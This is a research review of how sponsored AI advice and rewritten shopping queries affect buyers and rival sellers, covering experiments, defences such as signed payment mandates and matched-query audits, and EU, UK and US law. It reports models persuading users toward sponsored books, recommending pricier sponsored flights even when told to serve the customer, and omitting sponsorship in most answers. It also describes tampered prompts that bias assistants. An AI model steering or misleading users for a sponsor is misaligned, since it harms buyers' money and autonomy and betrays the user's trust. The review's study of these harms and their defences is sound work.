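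A better judge wouldn't fix this, because the missing information is in the original request. Yu et al. and Caville et al. both assume that the attacker can't alter the query. That is reasonable for a seller acting alone, but it excludes everyone else in the table. A platform that kept the shopper's original query could rank the same listings against both the original and the rewritten version and compare the results.

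## What sponsored advice does to shoppers and rival sellers

No published experiment appears to have altered real shoppers' queries, let them buy something and checked whether they were worse off. Lin and colleagues came close, but their participants only said which brand they would pick. Most of the evidence on harm concerns assistants that promote a product in their answers but leave the shopper's request unchanged.

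Steering can do harm in four ways. The shopper may buy a worse product, pay a higher price, or lose autonomy, which here means the chance to make up their own mind while knowing who is trying to influence them. A rival with a better product may also lose the sale. Any of these harms can happen without the others, so a study that finds no harm of one kind may have missed another.

### Books that a chatbot promoted

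The best evidence from real people comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro registered their predictions in advance, then ran two experiments with 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle books and chose one to receive. The software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest used a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

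| How the software promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

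*The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored. It is zero for anyone who noticed no bias.*

Choosing at random would give about 20%. There was no significant difference between a search page and a chatbot that listed sponsored books first, so the large effect came from telling the model to persuade. That effect was similar across all five models.

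The models praised sponsored books in nearly every conversation. They also talked down the other books by adding caveats or describing them in a flat sentence or two. These two tactics were the strongest predictors of whether a participant chose a sponsored book. The link is only a correlation, because the models chose when to use each tactic.

It isn't clear which row an altered query would resemble. If the alteration only changes the product order, it could have little effect on a human reader. But a model that receives "powerful" instead of "quiet" will also write reasons to prefer the powerful vacuum cleaner, and may dismiss the quiet one as weak. Even though nobody told the model to do this, it looks more like persuasion.

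### A worse purchase

Salvi and colleagues tested whether people valued the books they had picked by letting each participant keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, depending on the condition, and no two conditions differed significantly. If the chatbot had pushed people into choosing books they didn't want, more of them should have taken the dollar. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had genuinely convinced people.

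The result is evidence against a large loss, but a dollar is a coarse measure of regret. Suppose a reader values the promoted book at $3 and the best available book at $6. They would keep either one, so the test would show no harm despite the $3 loss. It would detect a loss only if the reader valued the best book at more than $1 and the promoted book at less. With about 400 people in each condition, the test could also easily have missed a real fall of five percentage points.

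The design limited the possible harm too. Each time the chatbot searched, it got the five books that best matched its query, and the software marked one of them as sponsored. The sponsored book was therefore about as good a match, on average, as the others, whereas a real sponsor's product might be the best or the worst of the five. Participants also weren't spending their own money, and a disappointing novel does less harm than a disappointing washing machine.

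Researchers have calculated the shopper's loss only in studies where they set the shopper's needs themselves, as Li did for the simulated shoppers who answered one-sided questions. The $1 test is the closest anyone has come to measuring the loss for real buyers.

### An accurate shortlist that does harm

Shoppers can also end up with a worse purchase even when nobody is steering them. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) shows this in a mathematical model of a market with three products that differ in quality. A platform sells the best product, A, and the worst, C. An AI assistant can also find the middle one, B, from an outside seller. The assistant knows exactly what each shopper wants and recommends the two products that are best for them.

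The shopper then compares those two and gives too much weight to whichever attribute stands out, price or quality, an effect economists call salience. This can undo the benefit of the assistant's help, as these invented figures show for one shopper.

| | Worth to the shopper | Price without AI | Price with AI | Gain with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 | $160 | $155 | $145 |
| B | $240 | Not offered | $110 | $130 |
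| C | $100 | $60 | $50 | $50 |

Without AI, the shopper buys A and gains $140, the difference between its worth and its price. With AI, the assistant correctly recommends A and B. A costs 41% more than B but is worth only 25% more, so the price difference stands out. Suppose the shopper now counts only 70% of each product's worth. A seems to offer 0.7 × 300 − 155 = $55, and B seems to offer 0.7 × 240 − 110 = $58. The shopper buys B and gains $130, which is $10 less than before, even though the assistant still recommends A and its price has fallen.

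Guo and colleagues call this an alignment paradox. The paradox affects only some shoppers, and consumers as a whole can still gain because others find better products or lower prices. An agent that chose for the shopper would avoid the mistake by picking A. But sellers would take that agent into account when setting prices, and in some markets prices would be higher than without AI.

The result depends on simplifying assumptions, including that the assistant knows the shopper perfectly, and the model can't be used to estimate how often such losses occur. But it shows that a bad purchase alone doesn't prove manipulation, since this shopper ended up with product B even though there was no sponsor, altered query or ranking error.

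### A higher price

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when a company's interests conflict with the user's. They had 23 models act as booking assistants for a travel company that earned extra commission from certain airlines. The company's instructions suggested, but didn't require, giving those airlines priority. A user then asked for a flight, and the model had to recommend either a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

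Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, Qwen-3 Next in 70%, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Rewording the company's instructions made no significant difference. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. In a separate test where the user could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the expensive one 21.4% of the time.

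Wu and colleagues instructed models to act only for the customer, only for the company, or equally for both. Most models shifted in the intended direction, but many did not fully favour the customer when told to. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to act only for the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus, without extended reasoning, recommended it much less often under every instruction. According to Li, *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) also varies the party that a shopping agent works for. Its subtitle attributes a bias over sponsorship to the agent's assigned role.

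*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that Wu and colleagues showed only that models follow instructions, and that they treated the cheapest flight as the best. The first objection is partly right, but obedience can't explain why, after the same suggestion, one model chose the sponsored flight in 28% of trials and another in 83%. As for the second, a wealthy traveller may prefer a better airline to a cheaper flight, but Wu and colleagues picked the sponsored airlines at random for each trial, so those airlines were no more likely to be better.

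The blog's strongest objection is that none of this shows a real travel site steering anyone. Liu (2026) writes in *TourMart* that no one can currently measure whether, or how much, a particular deployed travel agent favours higher commissions. Wu and colleagues therefore provide good evidence of what a company could get from an ordinary model with a mild instruction, but they do not estimate how much customers have overpaid.

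Travellers can reverse much of the effect by changing how they word their requests. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test on twelve models and tried four short additions to the user's prompt. The most effective one cut sponsored recommendations by an average factor of 47 across ten open models, and to zero across two OpenAI models. A query rewriter that shortens requests could delete this protective wording without the shopper knowing, which would bring back the original bias.

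### Lost autonomy

Even a shopper who likes a product may object to how they came to choose it. In the e-book experiment, only 22.3% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot said they had noticed any bias, and only 14.6% did when the chatbot was instructed to hide its aim. Those who noticed usually identified the right books, so the main problem was that most people didn't think to be suspicious.

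Warnings and "Sponsored" labels helped people identify the promoted books but didn't significantly change what they chose. A participant could see that a book was sponsored and still accept the chatbot's reasons for choosing it without question.

After the experiment, Salvi and colleagues told participants which books were sponsored and offered the $1 again. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions and by 3.2 points where the chatbot only listed sponsored books first. The fall of 1.2 points among people who used the search page was not significant. Only about a third of participants had originally kept their book, so five points is roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

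The books hadn't changed, so this drop is the clearest sign that some people minded the influence itself. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along. Most people who had kept their book still did, though, so they either didn't mind the influence or liked the book enough to overlook it.

Wu and colleagues also tested what models disclose when a user asks to book a flight with a particular airline and the model has information about a sponsored alternative. GPT-5.1 brought up the alternative 88% of the time. Across all the models, answers that mentioned the sponsored flight omitted the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and the price 21% of the time. The researchers found no false statements about the flights. View from the Wing points out that the users hadn't asked about sponsorship, but people seldom ask about an arrangement they don't know exists.

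A changed query could be even harder to notice. A cautious shopper can discount warm praise for a product labelled as sponsored. But if someone has replaced "quiet" with "powerful" in a shopper's query, the recommended vacuum may carry no label, and the reasons given for it may all be true. No study has measured how often people notice this kind of change when making a real purchase.

### Lost sales for rival sellers

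The effects on rival sellers are easier to study when AI does the buying. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed eight real Amazon products in two rows of four. An AI buyer received a general request, such as to find a good mousepad, and chose one product. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to measure the effect of each.

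All three models tested preferred the top row but favoured different columns. If Claude Sonnet 4 picked a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it would pick the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row. Telling the models to ignore position didn't remove the effect. The table shows how labels would affect a product that normally wins 10% of purchases.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
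|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Share with an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Price rise the badge would offset | 92% | 65% | 138% |

A "Sponsored" label slightly hurt a product's sales, although an advertiser may still benefit if the payment also buys a place in the top row. The platform's own endorsement badge had a much larger, positive effect. With the badge, a $20 mousepad could cost about $38 and still sell as often to Claude Sonnet 4. A platform that awarded badges for commercial reasons could therefore raise what shoppers pay and take sales from rival sellers.

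These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be less influenced by a product's position. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that position affected an AI buyer's choice mainly at lower levels of reasoning effort. They suggest that the information shown about a product may matter more than its place on the page.

AI buyers can also be easier to sway than people. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) compared 17 models with 30 human participants, who each made 50 choices between pairs of products. The models often responded three to ten times as strongly as people did to ratings, prices and nudges. The exact ratio is uncertain with so few people. But a rival seller that loses few customers to a sponsored placement when people shop for themselves might lose many more when agents shop for them.

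### Where one seller's gain comes from

Allouah and colleagues then let one seller in each product category improve its description with the help of an AI model told not to invent features. The average gain in market share was 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, so a few large gains account for much of the average.

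One of the largest gains went to an Aothia mousepad. Its new title added "Large" and moved "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" nearer the front. With GPT-4.1 as the buyer, the mousepad's share rose 21.8 points, while the shares of Amazon Basics, MROCO, SteelSeries and others fell. The same title gained 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it gained 2.0 points, which wasn't significant.

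The AI buyer always bought exactly one mousepad, so every sale that one seller gained was lost by another. Suppose 100 shoppers each buy one of four vacuum cleaners, and A, B, C and D sell 40, 30, 20 and 10 units. Steering then raises D's sales to 30. In the statistical model that Allouah and colleagues used, A, B and C would share the remaining 70 sales in the same 4:3:2 ratio as before.

| Vacuum cleaner | Sales before | Sales after | Change |
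|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 31.1 | −8.9 |
| B | 30 | 23.3 | −6.7 |
| C | 20 | 15.6 | −4.4 |
| D | 10 | 30 | +20 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 0 |

A loses the most because it started with the largest share. In a real shop, the products most like D would probably lose more than their proportional share, and a good advertisement might attract some customers who wouldn't otherwise have bought a vacuum.

We can't tell from the table whether the better product lost. If D was the right choice for 30 of these shoppers, the steering corrected a mistake. Allouah and colleagues had no measure of which mousepad was best, and Aothia's new title described real features, so the brand's gain isn't evidence of harm.

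They did measure lost sales for a better product in a simpler test without a sponsor. The listings were identical except that one had a slightly higher rating. When the difference was 0.1 stars, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the better-rated product 28.7% of the time. A gap that small matters little to a shopper, but the seller still loses the sale. Luo and colleagues' invented buying criteria also sometimes put the third-best product ahead of a clearly better one.

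Simulations go further but add little independent evidence. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models AI buyers for whom the best position adds 1.30 units of appeal, while the usual differences in quality and price amount to about 0.15. In this model, a worse product in a good position would usually be chosen over a better one, but only because of those starting weights, which are based on earlier experiments, including the mock shop.

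Some evidence suggests that real shoppers follow an assistant's recommendations to specific products. *Straight to the Product* (2026) linked people's AI conversations to their browsing at 20 large retailers. On 44% of the days when people looked at products in a store their assistant had named, they viewed a product from the assistant's answer, compared with 1.5% for products from comparable answers given to other people. Some shoppers may have wanted the product before they asked, so the recommendations may not explain the whole difference.

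The study also found that 89% of store visits after such an answer didn't come through a link from the assistant, so a store often can't tell that AI sent it a customer. A rival that the assistant left out has even less evidence of the assistant's influence, because the customer never visits.

### When the promoted product suits the buyer

Steering doesn't have to lead to a worse purchase. Li's one-sided questions did no harm in the 16 of 40 cases where the sponsored product was the best choice, and the average loss in the other 24 was 0.0912. If the sponsored product had been best in 30 cases, with the same average loss in the other 10, the average across all 40 would have been about 0.023 instead of 0.0547. Advertisers have some reason to target shoppers their products suit, since those shoppers are more likely to buy and less likely to return the product.

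But the sponsor gained nothing from those 16 harmless cases, because a neutral question had already led to its product. One-sided questions brought it 12 extra sales, all to shoppers who would have been better off with something else. When an assistant already finds the best product, any change caused by steering makes the choice worse.

Steering is therefore most likely to be harmless, or even helpful, when the ordinary recommendation is poor. Monaco and colleagues found that models tend to search for brands that are already popular. A small company with an unusually quiet vacuum cleaner might never reach the shortlist unless it paid for a place. A shopper who asked for a quiet vacuum would benefit from seeing that paid placement, and a clear label would let them ignore it.

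Sponsored advice can hurt rival sellers even when it doesn't hurt shoppers. Suppose two vacuum cleaners are equally quiet and powerful, cost the same, and would normally each get half the sales. If one maker pays an assistant to recommend only its own, every shopper still gets a vacuum as good as the best available, so their regret is zero. But the other maker loses every sale it would have made through that assistant.

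## Checks, signed instructions and laws that protect the original request

In Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment, labels showed people which books were sponsored, but the persuasive chatbot still led most of them to choose a sponsored book. A defence that acts on the query can work earlier, before a model writes reasons to buy the wrong product, but somebody has to know what the shopper first asked for. A store that changes "quiet vacuum cleaner" to "powerful vacuum cleaner" has both versions, but a chatbot that receives an altered prompt copied from a prompt library has only that version.

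### Showing shoppers the query

A shopping assistant could show the query it ran at the top of its results. Google has long done this when it corrects spelling, showing the corrected search and a link to the original. For the vacuum cleaner, the assistant might show "Left out: quiet. Added: powerful" next to a button that searches with the shopper's own words.

The display would have to leave out most changes. ChatGPT averaged about three searches per request in the donated conversations, which is few enough to read, but Google's Deep Search can run hundreds. Shoppers would soon ignore a list that included every corrected typo. The changes worth showing are dropped or added requirements and brands the shopper never mentioned.

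This works for changes whose effect a reader can guess. A reader can see that "powerful" doesn't mean "quiet", but can't tell by looking that "superior" helps Xbox. Answers also vary when the prompt stays the same, so a shopper who uses the button and gets two different shortlists can't conclude that the rewording caused the difference.

### Comparing the results with the original words

A platform that still has the shopper's original query can search with both that and the rewritten query, pool the products, and score them all against the original. In the earlier example, this would put vacuum cleaner A back in first place. The platform needs to search with the original query too because the rewritten one might not return A.

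Such a check lets a platform rewrite queries more freely. Taobao, for example, uses a separate verifier to check the requirements its rewriter drops. Repeating the original question was the most effective defence that Pan and colleagues compared on research agents.

Shoppers change their minds, though, so the first message isn't always the right one to protect. Someone may ask for a quiet vacuum cleaner, then remember their two dogs and decide that suction matters more. To handle this, a platform could record whether the shopper typed each requirement, tapped it in a suggestion or followed a link containing it, or whether the model inferred it from memory. The platform could then ask the shopper to confirm before letting a requirement from a link override one they typed.

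These protections don't help if the request was changed before it reached the platform. If a prompt library has already replaced the word "quiet", the platform compares the slanted request with itself and finds nothing wrong. The check also doesn't recover a need that never came up in the conversation because a question was one-sided.

### Averaging over several wordings

An assistant that has only the altered prompt can still put the same request in other words. It writes several paraphrases, answers each one, and ranks brands by how often they appear. Suppose a tampered wording names a brand 50% of the time and ten ordinary wordings average 20%. The combined rate is:

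(0.50 + 10 × 0.20) / 11 = 0.227, or about 23%

The tampering adds 30 points to the rate for a single answer but less than 3 points to the combined rate. Most of the benefit comes from the first few paraphrases: one lowers the rate to 35%, and four lower it to 26%. Running the tampered prompt eleven times would leave the rate at 50%.

Brand recommendations vary a lot with the model and the wording of the prompt. When Jack and colleagues gave the same prompt to an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model, the two lists of recommended brands had an average overlap of 0.33. Lightly rewording the prompt on a single model changed the list about as much. They didn't test whether averaging would reduce this variation.

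The closest test of this defence involves a different task, using LLM judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. Their verdicts also depend on how the instructions are worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that taking the most common verdict across several wordings agrees with human graders better than relying on one wording. The paper notes that some of the gain may come from judging repeatedly rather than from varying the words. The defence can protect a tampered shopping prompt only if varying the words helps, because repeating the same prompt leaves the tampering in place.

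If the assistant writes the paraphrases from the tampered prompt, averaging protects against synonym swaps much better than against a changed requirement. The assistant will probably replace "superior" with "best" or "top", which removes the wording the attacker relied on. But it will keep "powerful" in all ten paraphrases, because that looks like something the shopper wants. If those ten wordings name the brand 45% of the time, the combined rate is still about 45%.

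A system can also lose a user's genuine requirements when it rewords a query. *PersonalQuery-Benchmark* (2026), a test set for product search, rewrites queries for baby products, musical instruments and video games in different people's styles and adds typing errors. It discards misspelt versions that fail a similarity threshold of 0.90, then compares how well five search methods and two LLM rerankers handle the rest. An assistant could filter its own paraphrases in a similar way, but a similarity score may miss the loss of one important word, as it missed many invented buying criteria in Luo and colleagues' tests.

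Averaging results across paraphrases, even faithful ones, favours brands that appear whatever the wording, which are often the famous ones. A small maker of quiet vacuum cleaners might appear only when the shopper uses one precise phrase, so averaging would push it down the list. The method suits a vague request for a good games console better than a specialist's carefully worded request.

Generating eleven answers takes about eleven times as much computation as generating one, and more than 30 searches if each answer needs about three. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* trains a small model to predict which verdicts are stable and uses several wordings only for the others, which cut the average from 5 calls to 1.99. A similar reduction would bring eleven shopping answers down to between four and five, but someone would first have to train a predictor on shopping requests.

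### What a shopper signs, and when

Payment companies have begun to record what a user authorised an agent to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is the most detailed public design. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls each authorisation a mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and a payment mandate covers paying for it.

The protocol assumes that an LLM runs the shopping agent and treats that agent as a possible attacker. The user therefore approves mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code without an LLM. The order of signing depends on whether the user is present to approve the purchase.

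| Stage | User present | Agent buying alone |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works out the task | No signature | No signature |
| Before the agent assembles an order | No signature | User approves "open" mandates, which set limits and name the agent's key |
| Merchant prepares the order | Merchant signs it | Merchant signs it |
| Approval | User approves the finished order and the payment | Agent signs both with its own key |
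| Before payment | Merchant and payment companies check the mandates | They also check that the purchase fits the user's limits |
| Afterwards | Merchant and payment companies issue receipts | They issue the same receipts |

Both mandates contain a hash, a short code calculated from the text of the merchant's signed order. Any change to the order changes the hash. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which explains how the protocol fits into Google's wider commerce system, companies store the mandates as evidence of the user's consent.

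Suppose a prompt provider replaces "quiet" with "powerful" in a shopper's request. The agent then finds vacuum B, the merchant signs an order for it at $189, and the shopper approves. If somebody later raises the price to $209, the hashes no longer match and the merchant must reject the order. The hash check doesn't detect the changed word, because the shopper did approve B at $189, and in a later dispute the signature would count against the shopper.

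The protocol's specification makes this limit explicit by excluding how an agent determines the user's task. It does allow new kinds of constraint on an agent that buys alone, provided each has a defined type, a data format and a method of checking it in ordinary code. "Under $200" is easy to check. "Quiet" would have to be replaced with something measurable, such as "no more than 65 decibels", which code could check if merchants included a noise figure in their orders. Signing that constraint would protect a shopper if the agent later chose a louder machine, although a merchant could still lie about the noise.

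However, the agent drafts the limits. After a slanted prompt, it might propose a minimum suction but leave out a noise limit. The trusted surface would show the draft to the shopper, who would have to notice the omission. That is still a better chance of catching the problem than most shoppers get when a query is rewritten.

Mastercard developed a similar system, Verifiable Intent, with Google. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* describes a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised, compatible with AP2. Mastercard's project description, *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, labels the specification a draft, version 0.1. Its credentials form a chain from the card issuer to the user and from the user to the agent. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* reports that the system confirms the shopper's approval of the cart when the shopper is present and, when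 the agent acts alone, gives merchants enough information to decide whether to ask for further confirmation.

Pico (2026), in *Their Own Spec Names the Gap Commit Fills*, objects that proving an agent is authorised doesn't prove that it can be trusted. Pico writes for a company with a product to fill that gap, but the objection is sound, because an authorised agent can still act on a slanted request.

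Both designs also limit what each company learns. According to Mobile ID World's *Mastercard and Google Put Passkeys at the Heart of AI Payments*, no single participant in Verifiable Intent sees the full record. This protects shoppers' privacy, but it also prevents the merchant and the bank from comparing the purchase with the conversation that led to it.

A phone or browser could sign the shopper's words as they type them. Comparing the signed text with the query the agent receives would then reveal any later rewriting, including by a browser extension. But if the shopper pasted a slanted prompt from a prompt library, the device would sign it as the shopper's own words.

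### Auditing with matched queries

An outside auditor can test a prompt service without knowing what any individual shopper wants. The auditor writes a set of requests and sends both the original and the service's rewritten version of each to the same chatbot. All other conditions should match, including country and time of day, and the account used should have no saved memories. If the chatbot names one brand far more often in its answers to the rewritten requests, the service needs to explain why.

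The audit also needs harmless rewordings as controls, because any change in wording can affect how often a brand appears. Suppose the service's version makes Xbox appear in 50% of answers instead of 20%. That increase stands out if ten ordinary rewordings produce rates between 15% and 27%, but not if they produce rates between 5% and 60%.

Jack and colleagues' methods suit this kind of test. They spread repeated runs across the day and mixed the order of the models so that a temporary fault wouldn't affect only one model. They counted a brand only when two AI judges both found it in the answer. With 30 answers to one prompt, a measured rate near 50% had a margin of error of about 17 points either way. Narrowing that to 5 points would take about 385 answers, so it is usually better to average over many prompts. They also found low overlap between different companies' assistants, so another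 company's assistant can't serve as an unbiased baseline.

Methods that require less testing may help. Jack and colleagues cite PromptEval, which estimated a model's scores across 100 wordings of an exam with about as much testing as two wordings would normally require. They caution that shoppers phrase requests in far more ways than researchers have covered when validating such methods.

An auditor who checks 40 brands at the usual 5% significance level should expect about two false alarms. The auditor can avoid this by naming the suspected brand in advance or by retesting any brand that looks suspicious.

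How far an audit can go depends on access.

| What the auditor can use | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| The public website | Whether one wording favours a brand more than another |
| The queries the system ran | Whether it dropped or added a requirement |
| The products found, and a way to rank them again | Whether the query or the ranker caused the change |
| Sponsors, commission rates and contract dates | Whether the changes follow the money |

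Auditors should test the public website rather than the company's API, since the two can draw on very different sources. Even with everything in the table, an auditor couldn't always tell which shoppers got the wrong product, as the two identical headphone conversations showed, but the audit can establish a pattern across many requests.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors and researchers some power to examine platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires these companies to pay for independent audits every year. Article 40 lets approved researchers request data to study systemic risks, which include risks to consumer protection. Neither article covers a small prompt service or browser extension.

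### Paid rankings and misleading practices in EU law

Annex I of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law on misleading sales methods, lists practices that are illegal in all circumstances, so a regulator doesn't have to show that the practice changed anyone's purchase. Point 11a covers search results that don't clearly disclose paid advertisements or payments made specifically to rank products higher. Indirect payments count too, including a higher commission that specifically leads to a higher rank.

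The rule assumes that the seller pays whoever provides the search. If vacuum B's maker pays a store to suggest the word "powerful" and the store's own search then puts B first, a regulator could reasonably argue that the payment bought a higher rank. If the maker instead pays an independent prompt service, which provides no search results, the store returns honest results for the query it received and has no payment to disclose.

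The directive's general rules on misleading conduct fit that prompt service better. They forbid traders from hiding the commercial purpose of a practice when this is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The EU's Court of Justice reads "decision" broadly enough to include entering a shop. A service that promises to improve prompts while a brand pays it for the wording looks like a clear case of hidden commercial purpose.

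A retailer's "Summarize with AI" button is harder to challenge. Nobody has paid for a ranking, so point 11a doesn't apply. The label hides a promotional instruction, but a regulator would have to argue that this instruction is likely to change a consumer's decision, and nobody has measured how often it does.

The directive also says that services that let people search for products from different sellers must explain the main factors in their rankings and how much each matters. This covers searches by "keyword, phrase or other input", which seems broad enough to include a conversation. Search engines have a similar duty under a separate regulation. The explanation can be general, so a store could say it considers relevance, price and popularity without disclosing that it replaced the word "quiet". Whether a query rewriter counts as a main factor is untested.

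### Platform and AI law

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. The ban applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the consumer directive or data protection law already covers, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Much manipulation of shoppers therefore falls under the older consumer directive.

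Article 26 requires platforms to label each advertisement and state on whose behalf it appears, who paid for it and the main reasons a particular user is seeing it. A marketplace that sells a question about one brand would have to label the question and disclose these details. Article 27 requires platforms to set out in their terms and conditions the main factors behind their recommendations and any options for changing them.

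The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and distributes it to the public. A marketplace fits this definition, but an ordinary retailer with a summary button usually doesn't. A chatbot that answers one person in private doesn't clearly fit it, so it is unsettled whether these articles apply to assistants.

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The technique must seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Buying a noisier vacuum cleaner would be unlikely to count as significant harm, but losing a company's reserves on a biased assistant's advice, as a business owner does in Microsoft's hypothetical example, might. The Act's recitals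 also exempt ordinary advertising that complies with other laws. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that tools such as chatbots face minimal obligations under the Act in most cases.

### Deception law in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, conduct is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. Leaving out important information can be deceptive, and the commission doesn't have to prove that anyone bought the wrong thing.

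The closest precedent is the Federal Trade Commission's 2020 settlement with LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. The commission had accused the site of promising objective rankings while selling higher places in them. A prompt service that promises neutral help while letting companies pay to influence the wording looks much the same, although it never shows a ranking.

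A "Summarize" button could mislead people about what it does, but the commission would also have to show that the hidden instruction matters to their choices. A sponsored question is the simplest of the three, because the commission already treats an advertisement as deceptive if people can't recognise it as one. But even if the question is clearly labelled, shoppers may not realise that the sponsor also influenced which needs the assistant considered next.

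| Law | Slanted prompt suggestion | Pre-filled link | Sponsored question |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on undisclosed paid ranking | Untested, and weak if the money goes to an outside service | Doesn't apply without payment | Covers undisclosed paid results; untested whether a label on the question is enough |
| EU rules on misleading conduct | Strong if a service hides payment | Untested; effect on decisions unknown | Strong if people can't see that it is an advertisement |
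| EU duty to explain rankings | Misses outside services; untested for a store's own suggestions | Doesn't cover the retailer's button | Covers the store's search in general terms |
| Digital Services Act | Covers online platforms only | Usually misses the retailer; unsettled for the assistant | Requires advertising labels on platforms |
| AI Act ban on manipulation | Unlikely without significant harm | Unlikely without significant harm | Unlikely without significant harm |
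| FTC Act | Strong if a service claims to be neutral | Untested; the label may mislead | Strong if people can't see that it is an advertisement |

"Strong" here means the rule's wording fits the facts well. No court appears to have applied any of these laws to an altered shopping query.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

EU law may soon cover more of these cases. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the consumer directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would keep the existing list of banned practices, which includes undisclosed paid ranking.

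Article 10 would extend the ban on deceptive design to every trader with an online interface, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. That would include a retailer with a misleading "Summarize" button and a small prompt service, neither of which the Digital Services Act usually covers. The ban would apply to interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", but courts would still have to decide whether choosing one adjective in a suggested prompt counts as interface design. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for large infringements across the EU.

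The proposal also contains the first EU rules written for shopping agents, Articles 26 and 27, which Dolejš describes in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, an article in the Czech magazine *CIOtrends*. A company that offers an agent would have to give shoppers clear controls over it. On first use, the shopper would choose whether to approve every contract, only certain kinds (such as those above a price limit), or none. Before the shopper approves a contract, the agent would have to state the price and the seller's identity. The rules would apply even if the shopper approves every purchase, and perhaps to simple tools that don't use AI.

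Like a signed mandate, these controls come late in the process, so even a shopper who insists on approving everything may not learn that somebody removed "quiet" from the request. Dolejš also mentions a duty of disclosure meant to keep agents from becoming "double agents", which secretly serve someone other than the shopper. This duty addresses the problem more directly when the company behind the agent has a sponsor, but it wouldn't obviously help when the agent serves the shopper and an outside prompt service slanted the request.

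The proposal is not yet law. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council of the EU will discuss it next, and they may change it. The rules would apply 12 months after the final law enters into force. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the ideas but leave open whether the proposal would protect people well when they use AI agents.

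### Guidance from British regulators

Britain has relied on its existing law. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* summarises a 2026 paper in which UK regulators confirm that consumer law applies whether a person or an AI agent acts. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine companies up to 10% of their global turnover. The regulators' concerns include designs that put sales ahead of consumers' interests, and people handing over purchases that they can no longer easily scrutinise.

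The CMA has also published guidance for businesses that use AI agents. According to Cripps' *Agentic AI and consumers*, the guidance isn't legally binding, but it indicates how the CMA will enforce the law. The CMA won't accept an agent's autonomy or technical complexity as a mitigating factor. It expects businesses to test what their agents produce, step in when something goes wrong, and fix it quickly.

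Matched queries would be an obvious way to do that testing for a shopping assistant. The company that runs the assistant already has the original request, the rewritten one, the products its search returned and the list of sponsors, so it could run the full audit that outsiders can't.
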